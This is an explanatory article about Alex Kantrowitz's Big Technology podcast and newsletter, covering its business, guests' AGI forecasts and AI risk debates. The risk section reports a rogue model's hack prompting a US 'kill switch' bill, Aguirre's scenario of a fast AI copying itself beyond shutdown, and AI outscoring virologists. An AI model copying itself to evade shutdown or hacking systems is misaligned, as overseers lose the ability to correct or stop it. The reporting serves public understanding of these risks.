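# Alex Kantrowitz's Big Technology Podcast and its coverage of AGI and AI risk

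## The podcast, the newsletter and their audience

Big Technology is an independent newsletter and podcast about the technology industry. The American journalist Alex Kantrowitz founded it in 2020 and still runs it. Artificial intelligence has become its main subject. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have come on the show to discuss how close the industry is to machines that match human beings. Some of their critics have also been guests, including some who think the technology is overrated and others who think it could end in catastrophe.

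Before becoming a reporter, Kantrowitz bought online ads and then sold ad software at a company called Operative, as he recounted in November 2022 on The Rebooting Show, a podcast about media businesses. He then spent a couple of years at *Ad Age* and about five as a technology reporter in BuzzFeed's San Francisco bureau. His book *Always Day One*, on culture and leadership inside the tech giants, came out on 7 April 2020, near the peak of the first Covid wave. He wanted to write about the book's themes, but BuzzFeed had him finding out whether people were getting refunds on cancelled holiday rentals. He was also tired of the emails with the subject line "Difficult decisions" that tended to arrive each January.

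Accounts of when Big Technology was founded differ by a few weeks. According to the transcript *Big Technology AI Summit (full)* (2026), Kantrowitz told his audience that he promoted the book to an empty hall on 18 May 2020, then left BuzzFeed and started Big Technology a week later. The Business of Business (2021) also gives May, but The Org's online career profile, *Alex Kantrowitz*, gives June. He probably left BuzzFeed in late May and may have begun publishing regularly in June. According to The Org, he joined the business channel CNBC as an on-air contributor that July and has made more than 100 appearances since.

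Kantrowitz pitched readers partly on tone. He told The Rebooting Show that in 2020 the technology press was busy with Donald Trump and content moderation, covered both in a "somewhat frenzied" way, and paid little attention to innovation. He thought he could cover technology more calmly, and said, "I'm not in journalism to push an agenda." He also made an economic argument for this approach, saying that a writer who depends on social media has a reason to be inflammatory, while one with an email list only has to keep people from unsubscribing.

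### The formats

Kantrowitz added the podcast to his plans almost as an afterthought. He saw that Brian McCullough, who hosts the *Techmeme Ride Home* podcast, was looking for hosts. When he called, he heard that business was good. He also thought that people who would not otherwise talk to an independent reporter might agree to a podcast, because "everybody loves to be on podcasts". This matters a good deal for his later interviews with AI executives.

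Most weeks, the podcast releases an interview midweek, usually on Wednesday, and on Friday Kantrowitz discusses the news with Ranjan Roy, who writes the business newsletter Margins. About once a month, M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology site Spyglass, joins for another news discussion. Kantrowitz also releases extra episodes at short notice for big events. The podcast directory Play Podcasts listed 524 episodes by mid-May 2026, with a median length of 55 minutes. The busiest year was 2025, with 118 episodes.

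Despite their chatty titles, the Friday discussions are important to the podcast's coverage of AI risk, because they are usually where it first takes up a laboratory's latest alarming announcement. The hosts are business journalists and treat such announcements with suspicion. According to the episode notes in Metacast's *Big Technology Podcast* listing, they asked in April 2026 whether Mythos, a new Anthropic model, was "marketing or a legit breakthrough". In June they discussed Anthropic's statement that AI might be close to improving itself, and the next item on the agenda was "Is that marketing?" The question is fair, since Anthropic was about to sell shares, but it concerns the company's motive, and two generalists can discuss that for an hour without getting far into whether the statement is true.

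The newsletter started as one article a week. It now carries columns, reported profiles and edited transcripts of some of the larger interviews, so remarks on the podcast can reach people who never listen to it. Kantrowitz is no longer its only writer. The newsletter directory Reletter also lists Kristi Coulter, who wrote a memoir about her career at Amazon.

### How it pays for itself

Advertising supported Big Technology from early on. Kantrowitz disliked paywalls on principle and thought one would slow his growth, but ad income goes up and down, so he looked for other revenue. He earned some from his CNBC work and some by licensing his articles to outlets including Slate, Medium and The Observer, pitching them as lightly edited technology reporting at a quarter or a third of the usual cost. The podcast joined LinkedIn's podcast network, which helped distribute it.

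By November 2022 he had changed his mind about subscriptions, and he told The Rebooting Show that not charging from the beginning had been "a very bad business decision". He planned a paid tier for January 2023 at about $100 a year, though the show's host, Brian Morrissey, urged him to charge $250. He launched the tier nine months late, announcing it on 24 October in *Big Technology Is Going Paid With Deeper Coverage and New Features* (2023). Subscribers would get a second podcast called *Big Tech War Stories*, a feature called The Panel and Coulter's column on Amazon. A year later, in *Looking Back* (2024), he wrote that he had "hated the idea of asking loyal readers for money", but had introduced the tier because the market for newsletter advertising had begun to cool and he was worried about whether the publication would last.

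He ended up charging less than he had planned. In early 2025 Sidestack, a third-party directory of newsletters, listed *Big Technology* at $80 a year or $8 a month, with "100+" paying subscribers. Sidestack seems to sort paid subscribers into broad bands, so the true number could have been several hundred. If it was below 1,000, subscriptions at the full annual price brought in between $8,000 and $80,000 a year. That would help a small operation but would hardly pay for a journalist, a producer and two or three episodes a week, so advertising very likely still brought in most of the revenue.

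In October 2025 Amplitude Media Partners (2025), a company that sells podcast ads, announced that it had become the show's exclusive sales agent and that the podcast would start running ads read by the host. Kantrowitz promised to keep the show "ad-light". There are also live events, notably a one-day AI Summit in San Francisco in June 2026, with tickets at $95 and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as the closing guest.

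### How many people it reaches

The newsletter grew quickly at first, then more slowly. By Kantrowitz's own count, it had more than 10,000 subscribers in July 2021 (*What I've Learned In A Year On Substack*, 2021) and 93,000 by November 2022, a roughly ninefold rise. Morrissey (2022), in *Big Technology's Alex Kantrowitz on where tech goes next*, rounded the later figure up to "nearly 100,000". Sidestack listed about 154,000 free subscribers in early 2025, a further increase of two thirds in a little over two years.

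Free subscribers stay on the newsletter's list until they unsubscribe, whether or not they open it. Kantrowitz reported that one issue in the autumn of 2022 drew 43,000 views in its first day, when the list had 93,000 subscribers. Fewer than half of them had therefore looked at it by then, and some of the views were presumably repeat visits or came from people who weren't on the list.

Much less information is available about the podcast's audience. Publicity for the 2026 summit, on Bay Area Science's *Big Technology AI Summit* page, gave only an inexact promotional figure of "millions of downloads annually". Two million downloads spread over the 118 episodes of 2025 would be about 17,000 an episode, and five million would be about 42,000, but some of each year's downloads are of older episodes. The typical audience for one interview is therefore probably in the tens of thousands, which is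 respectable for a specialist show but small compared with television.

Downloads are also an imprecise measure of audience. Podnews' *Big Technology Podcast* page explains that the companies measuring the show estimate its audience partly from each device's internet address and the label its app uses to identify itself. One person with a phone and a laptop can be counted as two listeners. Automatic downloads count even if nobody plays the episode, and the figure doesn't show whether a listener reached the part about AGI.

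In a 2025 retrospective for its fifth anniversary, Big Technology named YouTube and ChatGPT as "surprising new sources of growth". The podcast's download figure doesn't include YouTube views, so it leaves out some of the audience. In 2021, Kantrowitz had praised newsletters and podcasts because they freed him from the social media algorithms that BuzzFeed depended on. YouTube, however, brings back an algorithm and some of the old pressure to be provocative. Episode titles such as "Are We Screwed If AI Works?" and "Is The AI Going To Escape?" sound less cool-headed than Kantrowitz did in 2020, although a title is a poor guide to an episode's content.

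It is even harder to establish who these people are. In marketing material, the summit's organizers called Big Technology "the podcast AI leaders listen to", and Amplitude promised advertisers one of the most influential audiences in the business. Kantrowitz was more candid about his podcast subscribers in 2021, when he told The Business of Business, "I don't know who subscribes to me."

### From Big Tech to AI

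The Big Technology newsletter and podcast did not start as a project about AI. Penguin Random House's *Alex Kantrowitz* page, his book publisher's biography, describes Big Technology as a newsletter and podcast about Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. In Kantrowitz's 2022 conversation with Morrissey, the technology topics were interest rates, Apple's advertising rules, Facebook's metaverse and TikTok, and AI came up last. DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, had impressed Kantrowitz, and he was using it to illustrate his articles.

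Earlier in 2022, Kantrowitz had interviewed Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. According to Kantrowitz, Lemoine announced on arriving that Google had just fired him, and the episode became news around the world. OpenAI released ChatGPT four months later.

Since then the podcast has turned almost entirely to AI. In summer 2025 it still ran episodes on the trade war, brain-computer interfaces and university funding, the last with former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. LanguaTalk's *Big Technology Podcast* page lists 29 episodes for January to March 2026, and every title contains the word AI or the name of an AI company or product. But only one title mentions AGI and only one mentions AI safety. Most of the others are about money, products and the contest between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

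The show describes itself as featuring "plugged-in insiders and outside agitators", and its guests include both, though more of them are insiders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic appeared in July 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI in December 2025 and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in January 2026. Brockman appeared twice in April 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, was a guest in November 2025, and moon.fm, another podcast directory, lists Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as a guest in October 2026.

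Guests worried about AI have included Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped found the field. Evan Hubinger and Monte MacDiarmid, who work at the AI lab Anthropic, came on in December 2025 to explain how an AI model had "learned to be bad". The doubters have included Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, who came on in March 2025 to discuss why AI could not make its own discoveries, and the writer Ed Zitron, who attacked the industry's finances that July. StationLM's *Big Technology Podcast* page also lists Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer of the field, whose July 2026 episode was titled "AI Already Feels Pain, Loves, and Is Self-Aware". Politicians, Pentagon officials and philosophers have appeared as well. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company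 Box, may have been the most frequent interview guest in the year to June 2026, with five appearances. He had answered Kantrowitz's email when the podcast was four episodes old.

### The words the guests use

These people use the same terms but do not always mean the same thing by them. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches human ability across all or nearly all mental tasks. Guests disagree on the exact test, and Amodei rejects the term. The vagueness has practical effects. In April 2026 Brockman said AGI was 70 to 80 per cent achieved, which no one can check without knowing what remains to be done. OpenAI and Microsoft had an AGI clause in their partnership until they dropped it that spring. Superintelligence is AI that goes well beyond the best human ability.

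A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a given level. It is clear only if that level is clearly defined, since two guests who name the same year for AGI may mean different things by the term. Much of the disagreement concerns large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. An LLM is a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting a huge number of internal values. It is first trained to predict what comes next in vast amounts of text.

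Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. People who expect that work to fail, or who want to slow AI down until it succeeds, are sometimes called doomers, a dismissive word that covers a wide range of views. At the 2026 summit, Levie described a scale from doomers who were already afraid of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to accelerationists, who want progress as fast as possible. He placed himself about two thirds of the way towards the accelerationists.

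## Whether today's methods lead to AGI: Amodei, Hassabis, Suleyman and LeCun

Four of the podcast's best-known guests on AGI disagree about how far large language models (LLMs) can go. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks improving them in roughly the ways the industry already knows will probably be enough to reach AGI. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft leans the same way, though the dates he gives are less consistent. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks LLMs are a necessary part of AGI but that something important is still missing. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he appeared on the show, thinks LLMs are useful products but won't lead to human-level intelligence.

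| Guest | Date | Role of LLMs | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | January 2025 | Not yet enough | AGI in 2028 to 2030 |
| LeCun | March 2025 | A minor component at most | A practical alternative in 2028 to 2030 |
| Suleyman | April 2025 | Much further to go | AGI in about 2035 |
| Amodei | July 2025 | Probably the whole route | 75 to 80% chance of no stall before mid-2027 |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | A key component | AGI in 2031 to 2036 |

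### The case for scaling

Amodei starts from scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers increase computing power, data and model size. In the Big Technology Podcast episode *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (30 July 2025), he described two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from a mass of internet text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. He thought both stages were still improving models. On SWE-bench, a test in which models repair faults in real software, scores had risen from about 3 per cent to between 72 and 80 per cent in 18 months. Progress on more subjective tasks was slower, which he called a temporary obstacle.

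He also thinks people misjudge exponential growth. Something that doubles every six months doubles four times in two years, so two years before it arrives it is only one-sixteenth of the way there, and people assume it is far off.

The arithmetic of doubling is right, and it helps explain why an insider and a sensible outsider can disagree about the same model. But a forecast based on it needs a quantity that doubles and a value of that quantity that counts as reaching AGI. Revenue and computing power can double, whereas intelligence has no agreed unit, and a test score can't exceed 100 per cent. Amodei also calls the terms AGI and superintelligence "totally meaningless", so his forecast has no defined endpoint. He put the chance that models would stop improving within two years at 20 or 25 per cent, perhaps for lack of data or computing power, perhaps for reasons nobody understood. He said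 that if this happened, everyone would make fun of his warnings, and he was fine with that.

Suleyman had made a more modest version of the case that April. When Kantrowitz suggested that the models had reached diminishing returns, he answered "No way, Jose", as Kantrowitz reported in *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman*. Asked about pre-training alone, Suleyman allowed that gains had maybe come a little more slowly than over the previous four orders of magnitude, a ten-thousandfold increase. He said developers were now using the computing power for later stages of training and for the model's work when it answers, and that capabilities were still improving massively. The concession about pre-training is bigger than it sounds, because if those gains were slowing, continued progress depended on developers finding other productive uses for computing power, as they had so far.

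Suleyman's dates are harder to pin down. Before the April episode, he had forecast AGI in five to seven years, on more advanced hardware, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft AI CEO predicts AGI within 7 years*. A chapter title in Big Technology's description of the April episode gives his prediction as "a decade away". By 6 November 2025, he was writing in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that models able to reason step by step had taken the field past "an inflection point on the journey towards superintelligence". He returned to the podcast that month for "Could LLMs Be The Route To Superintelligence?" In a separate interview, *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*, he called superintelligence "just around the corner".

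Suleyman defines superintelligence as going far beyond AGI, so it can hardly be round the corner if AGI is ten years away. He may have changed his mind as reasoning models improved, or he may have used the phrase loosely. He was explaining why Microsoft needed its own models over the next five to ten years, so he may have meant that superintelligence was still several years away.

### Learning after training

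Kantrowitz raised LLMs' lack of continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, with both Amodei and Hassabis. A trained LLM can search the web and use the text in its context window, which is the text available to it while it works, but the underlying model doesn't change. Kantrowitz read Amodei a remark by Dwarkesh Patel, another podcaster who interviews AI researchers, that the lack of continual learning was "a huge, huge problem".

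Amodei replied that LLMs could transform the economy even if nobody solved the problem. He asked Kantrowitz to imagine a Nobel-winning biologist who can't absorb any new information. That would be a serious handicap, but ten million such people would still make a lot of breakthroughs. He also doubted that the problem would last. Models already learn within the context window, and he saw no technical reason it couldn't hold 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. Reasoning had also looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, until reinforcement learning dealt with it.

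The biologist example is the stronger argument because it doesn't depend on any future discovery. The appeal to precedent is weaker because overcoming one obstacle is little evidence that the next can be overcome. A very long context window may also be more like a thick notebook than a learned skill.

Hassabis gives the problem more weight, since for him learning is "synonymous with intelligence". In January 2026 he told an audience at Davos that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before AGI, as Kantrowitz reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (2026). His candidates were continual learning, better memory, context windows that keep only what matters, and better long-term planning. He accepted that scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but if pushed he would bet against it. He hoped to combine large models with methods like those DeepMind's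 AlphaZero used to teach itself board games from scratch. But games are much easier than the real world, and he said nobody had yet found a way to change a large model while it is in use.

Amodei and Hassabis disagree less than they seem to. When Kantrowitz told Amodei in 2025 that Hassabis expected to need a couple of new techniques, Amodei answered that Anthropic was developing new techniques every day. Both companies scale up what works and look for new methods. The two men differ over whether the missing piece will be another ordinary improvement or a discovery comparable to the transformer, the Google design behind today's LLMs. It will be hard to tell which until someone finds it, and even then I expect the two companies to describe it differently.

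### Whether AGI has already "whooshed by"

The dates also depend on what counts as AGI. Sam Altman tried to set that question aside in a December 2025 interview, which Kantrowitz published as *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win* (2025). He said the industry had never defined AGI, so he proposed agreeing that it "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much so far. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* also quotes his candidate test for superintelligence. A system would pass if it did a better job as US president, head of a major company or leader of a very large laboratory than any person could, even a person using AI.

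Kantrowitz took the proposal to Hassabis a month later. "I'm sure he does wish that, but absolutely not," Hassabis said. He objected to turning AGI into a marketing term and defined it as a system with all human cognitive abilities, including the rarest. It would have to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity, and a new genre of art, as Picasso did. It would also have to propose important conjectures, which he considered much harder than proving them. He included physical skill too, where he thought robots were still far behind. He thought such a system was five to ten years away.

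Kantrowitz objected that many people would call this superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed, since individual humans had done each of these things. But no one person has done them all. Einstein did not compose like Mozart, and neither was an elite athlete. A system that passed the whole test would outdo every person who has ever lived, so Hassabis's AGI is close to what others mean by superintelligence. Altman's proposal has the opposite fault, because he would declare the milestone passed without saying what it was, which is convenient for a company that set out to build AGI.

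The test also matters because Hassabis's forecast for AGI moved further away in a year when the models improved a great deal. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz, "I think we're probably three to five years away" (transcript in Kantrowitz's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, 2025). Counting from each interview, his forecast went from 2028–2030 to 2031–2036, and the two ranges don't overlap.

His core definition hardly changed. Both times, he asked for all human cognitive abilities and used relativity as an example. However, he didn't mention the artists and athletes when discussing AGI in the 2025 conversation, and robotics alone might account for several extra years. He didn't explain the new figure when he gave it. He also seems to expect large effects well before AGI. Later in the Davos conversation, which Kantrowitz also published as *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, he called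 AI the most transformative technology in human history and asked, "Is it two years or five years?"

### LeCun's case for world models

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks that all these companies use, so his doubts about LLMs carry some weight. Kantrowitz opened *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries* (19 March 2025) with Patel's question of why LLMs, if they have memorised almost everything people have written, haven't made a single new connection that led to a discovery.

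LeCun said that one should not expect it of LLMs. He distinguished between retrieving a known solution, solving a new problem and asking a good question. LLMs, he said, were very good at retrieval, poor at new problems and "not good at all" at asking the right questions. He was not much impressed by the new reasoning models either. In his account, reasoning means searching through possible solutions for one that works, and an LLM has no built-in mechanism for doing this. Developers add one by having the model produce many answers and a second system pick the best. He compared this with writing software by generating more or less random instructions and testing every program that results. He said people work differently, since they can imagine turning a floating cube through 90 degrees and see, without using words, that it looks the same as before.

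He listed four things that intelligent animals have and current AI lacks: an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. His remedy is a world model, an internal representation of how the world behaves that a system can use to predict the results of its actions.

He went through a calculation on Big Technology Podcast to support this. A typical large LLM trains on about 30 trillion tokens, or word fragments. At three bytes each, that comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two optic nerves together carry two megabytes a second, the child has also taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes. LeCun concluded that text is too poor a source for human-level intelligence.

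LeCun's calculation is correct, but I don't think it proves as much as he wants. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so a byte from the optic nerve probably holds much less new information than a byte of text. Children born blind also grow up with normal intelligence on far less data, though LeCun would fairly point out that they have touch. Still, the calculation gives good reason to think that children learn about gravity and solid objects in a way that reading can't replace.

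LeCun and Hassabis both want world models but disagree about how to get them. Hassabis points to DeepMind's video generator, Veo. If it can produce a realistic scene, he reasons, it must have some intuitive grasp of how liquids and objects behave. LeCun told Kantrowitz that better video generation was "absolutely" the wrong approach. An LLM can give a probability to every possible next token because there are only about 100,000 of them, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun also considers this unnecessary, since a person who lets go of an upright pen knows it will fall without knowing which way.

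His alternative is JEPA, short for joint embedding predictive architecture. Researchers hide a large part of a video, then run the full and damaged versions through neural networks that turn each into an abstract summary. They train another network to predict the full video's summary from the damaged one's. Because the system doesn't have to redraw the missing pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details such as the direction of the pen. LeCun said the summaries were good at showing what action was taking place in a video, or whether its events were physically possible. These were early results, and the system was still far from being able to plan a day's activities.

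On an earlier visit, LeCun tried to show the limits of LLMs by having Kantrowitz ask ChatGPT what happens to a sheet of paper held in both hands when one hand lets go, and the answer was nonsense. By March 2025 ChatGPT got it right, and LeCun suggested that OpenAI might have trained it on that question. This is quite possible, but if he always explains right answers this way while taking wrong ones as evidence that LLMs lack understanding, no quiz could count against his view.

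LeCun said there was "absolutely no way in hell" that scaling up LLMs would produce human-level AI within two years, and he rudely dismissed Amodei's image of a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. He thought architectures of his own kind might become practical in three to five years. Hassabis had given the same figure for AGI two months earlier, but LeCun was talking about a working method and did not expect AGI to arrive on a single day. He did not think the money going into data centres was wasted, since a billion people might use even today's assistants. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would build world models.

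Hassabis told the Davos audience that he did not agree with LeCun that LLMs were "some kind of dead end". LeCun's position was slightly softer. He had told Kantrowitz that future systems might use an LLM as one component, to turn thoughts into language, much as a small region called Broca's area does in the brain. Hassabis expects large models to do a good part of the thinking as well.

### The claims at the end of 2026

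Patel's question about discoveries is now out of date, at least for mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a full year was four. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considered the construction in the proof completely new.

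LeCun had said that the next two years might bring a system with a gigantic memory, but not one that could invent solutions to new problems. He was wrong within 19 months, because AI produced new proofs that it couldn't have retrieved from memory. He could still reply that mathematics suits the method he criticised unusually well, since a computer can check proofs and discard the failures. But that would only defend his claim about LLMs "in their purest form", which the laboratories stopped relying on some time ago. Blind search is also a poor description of the results. djbinder found that counterexamples, which one might expect such a search to be best at finding, made up a smaller share of AI's results than of human ones.

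Hassabis's test has held up better, because he wanted a system that could pose its own problems, and people posed these. But his remark in January that current systems were "nowhere near" the highest human creativity now looks too strong for mathematics. The proofs aren't evidence about robots, and no AI has yet produced a successor to general relativity. The proofs also don't show that models can learn continually, since a model can finish a proof in one long session and remember none of it the next day. They do support Amodei's example of the biologist, because systems with this handicap have transformed a field, though one where answers are unusually easy to check.

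Sixteen months into the 24 that Amodei's forecast covers, the stall he said was possible has not happened. That is consistent with his estimate of the risk, but it would also be consistent with an estimate of 5 or 50 per cent.

Amodei's revenue figures can be checked more exactly. In July 2025 he said that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold in each of the previous two years and had reached perhaps $4.5 billion. This must be an annualised figure, meaning what the company would earn in a year at its current rate, because it had started that January at $1 billion. Another tenfold rise would have given $45 billion by July 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion from July to September. That is $68 billion a year, so Anthropic grew faster than this projection, which Amodei had been careful not to promise.

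Quarterly revenue growth has already slowed, however, from about 144 per cent to about 47 per cent in the following quarter. Four quarters at 47 per cent would multiply revenue by a little under five, which is extraordinary for a company of that size but only about half the yearly multiple in Amodei's exponential.

The $68 billion doesn't measure how close AGI is, because revenue depends on prices, competition, chip supply and how quickly customers change their habits. It could rise for years while the models stayed the same, as more firms found uses for them. The income from an improvement also depends on who is buying. Amodei said that if a model went from undergraduate to doctoral level in biochemistry, perhaps 1 per cent of consumers would care, while a drug company such as Pfizer might pay ten times as much.

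## How dangerous AI is: former insiders, safety advocates and laboratory heads

AI companies decide for themselves when their systems are safe to release. In July 2024, two guests on the podcast argued that this was too much power for a company to hold alone. William Saunders had resigned from OpenAI that February after three years there, most recently on its Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems smarter than their human supervisors. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, was working pro bono for Saunders and other AI company employees who wanted to speak openly about the dangers.

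### Saunders, Lessig and the right to warn

Saunders said he used to ask himself whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic. Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* reports that Saunders admired Apollo because it had enough redundancy to bring everyone home when Apollo 13 went wrong. The Titanic was reputed to be unsinkable and had too few lifeboats. Saunders thought OpenAI was on course to change the world but released things with the priorities of a product company. One example of a lifeboat in AI, according to Windows Central's *A former OpenAI employee left*, is holding back a new model while researchers study the harm it could do.

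The comparison makes Apollo look safer than it was, since a launch-pad fire killed three of its astronauts in 1967. When Business Insider raised the programme's safety failures, Saunders replied that no new technology has zero risk and that he wanted OpenAI to take "all possible reasonable steps". Delaying a launch is also more like slowing down among icebergs than adding lifeboats. But the Titanic does support his argument in another way, because it shows that a company can obey every rule and still be unprepared. The ship carried more lifeboats than British law required, as the rules hadn't kept up with the size of ships.

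Later that summer, Saunders told the AI critic Gary Marcus that current AI was not all that scary and that he was not worried about any particular product OpenAI was about to release. According to Marcus, in *Scoop*, Saunders's concern was that one person at the top of a company could make a decision affecting all of humanity, and no law would prevent it.

Saunders was more specific in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee that September (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). He said that for long periods, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said the Superalignment team's leaders had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that only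 about 16 remained. These accounts describe a pattern of decisions, mostly from the perspective of people who had left in protest. The security claim is the strongest because an outside auditor with access could have checked it.

Outsiders had no such access. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a right to warn about AI risks. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They wanted AI companies to set up an anonymous channel for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Under their proposal, if that channel failed, or until one existed, staff could go to the public without retaliation, sharing confidential information if necessary. Companies would also allow open criticism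 as long as trade secrets were protected, and would stop using non-disparagement agreements or the threat of withholding vested shares. Kokotajlo had risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign such an agreement, though OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

Deciding when the channel has failed is the hard part. Employees who wrongly conclude that it has can't take back what they disclose, but leaving the decision to the company could keep a real danger secret for years. The signatories left the judgement with employees until an adequate channel existed, which at least gave companies a reason to build one.

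OpenAI did not immediately answer when Benzinga asked about the Titanic remark. It had replied to the letter in June, saying it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also had a hotline for anonymous concerns, but the signatories wanted more than an internal channel. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) called the charges thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the *New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer acknowledged that the confidentiality agreements may explain why there was so little detail.

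The law has moved slowly since then. Saunders supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have let employees take concerns to the state's attorney general. OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager with power to act. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, describes how late amendments narrowed the protected group to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. SB 53 therefore probably leaves out many of the engineers who could have stolen GPT-4, and it does not protect people who go to the press.

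In the U.S. Senate, six members from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which would protect employees who report security vulnerabilities as well as violations. Employees could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* still showed the bill in committee in June 2026. That month, two House members proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on its final wording, the proposal could weaken SB 53 before Congress has passed a replacement.

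In August, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) was still urging Congress to act. It cites an OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but an independent body like the one the letter proposed would at least have had a dated record of any warnings she gave it.

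### Hendrycks on viruses, hacking and loss of control

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco. In March 2025 he and Kantrowitz discussed virology, hacking and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The first two are mainly dangers of misuse, where AI gives a malicious person skills that used to take years to acquire, while loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm.

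Published papers already explain a good deal about how to grow viruses, but most people lack practical knowledge, such as why a particular culture died. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025), which Hendrycks's centre helped to produce, came out a month after the interview and asks about this kind of laboratory problem. Expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and manual skill to make a working weapon. But Saunders had told the Senate seven months earlier that OpenAI's newest model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat, and a model that outscores experts could be more useful to people who aren't experts.

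Hacking is harder to judge because defenders can use the same skills to find and repair flaws. But defenders need time to install repairs. A hospital may take months to install one that an attacker can study in an afternoon. By July 2026, hacking had also become difficult to separate from loss of control. In *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on a bill that would let the US government shut down or restrict risky models. The bill's sponsors were responding to an "unprecedented" hack by a rogue model, which the headline linked to OpenAI.

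### Aguirre on pulling the plug

The kill-switch bill rests on the idea that someone can always unplug an AI system, a common answer to fears about loss of control. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute had argued on the podcast in August 2025 that this would not be so simple with one that works fast and on its own.

If a system works 50 times as fast as its supervisors and they take a week to decide whether something has gone wrong, it has had the equivalent of almost a year. A system connected to the internet might have copied itself elsewhere by then, in which case unplugging one data centre would achieve little. A company or a hospital might also have come to depend on it so heavily that nobody wanted to switch it off. A government with the legal power to order a shutdown would still have to notice the problem in time.

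This argument does not mean that today's models are impossible to stop. The largest run on scarce, expensive chips in data centres that companies control, and a copy would also need hardware to run on. The argument gets stronger as models need less hardware and people give them more freedom to act. It supports building in limits and automatic cut-offs before a system goes into use, because supervisors may be too slow to intervene afterwards.

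### Hinton on superintelligence and company promises

Geoffrey Hinton appeared on the podcast in the first week of June 2026. He asked Kantrowitz how many examples he knew of a much less smart thing controlling a much smarter one, and Kantrowitz answered, "Zero."

That was too quick, because boards of directors control engineers who are cleverer than they are, and Hinton himself has often mentioned the baby who controls its mother. But the engineers are only slightly cleverer, and they depend on wages and the law. The mother does what the baby wants because she cares about the baby, and Hinton's more hopeful proposal is to build AI with the same motive. In an extract in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI safety*, he said he had become more optimistic over the previous year or two because he could see two possible ways to survive superintelligence. One was to design systems that care about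 people. The other, which he credited to the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, was to build systems that make predictions but can't act.

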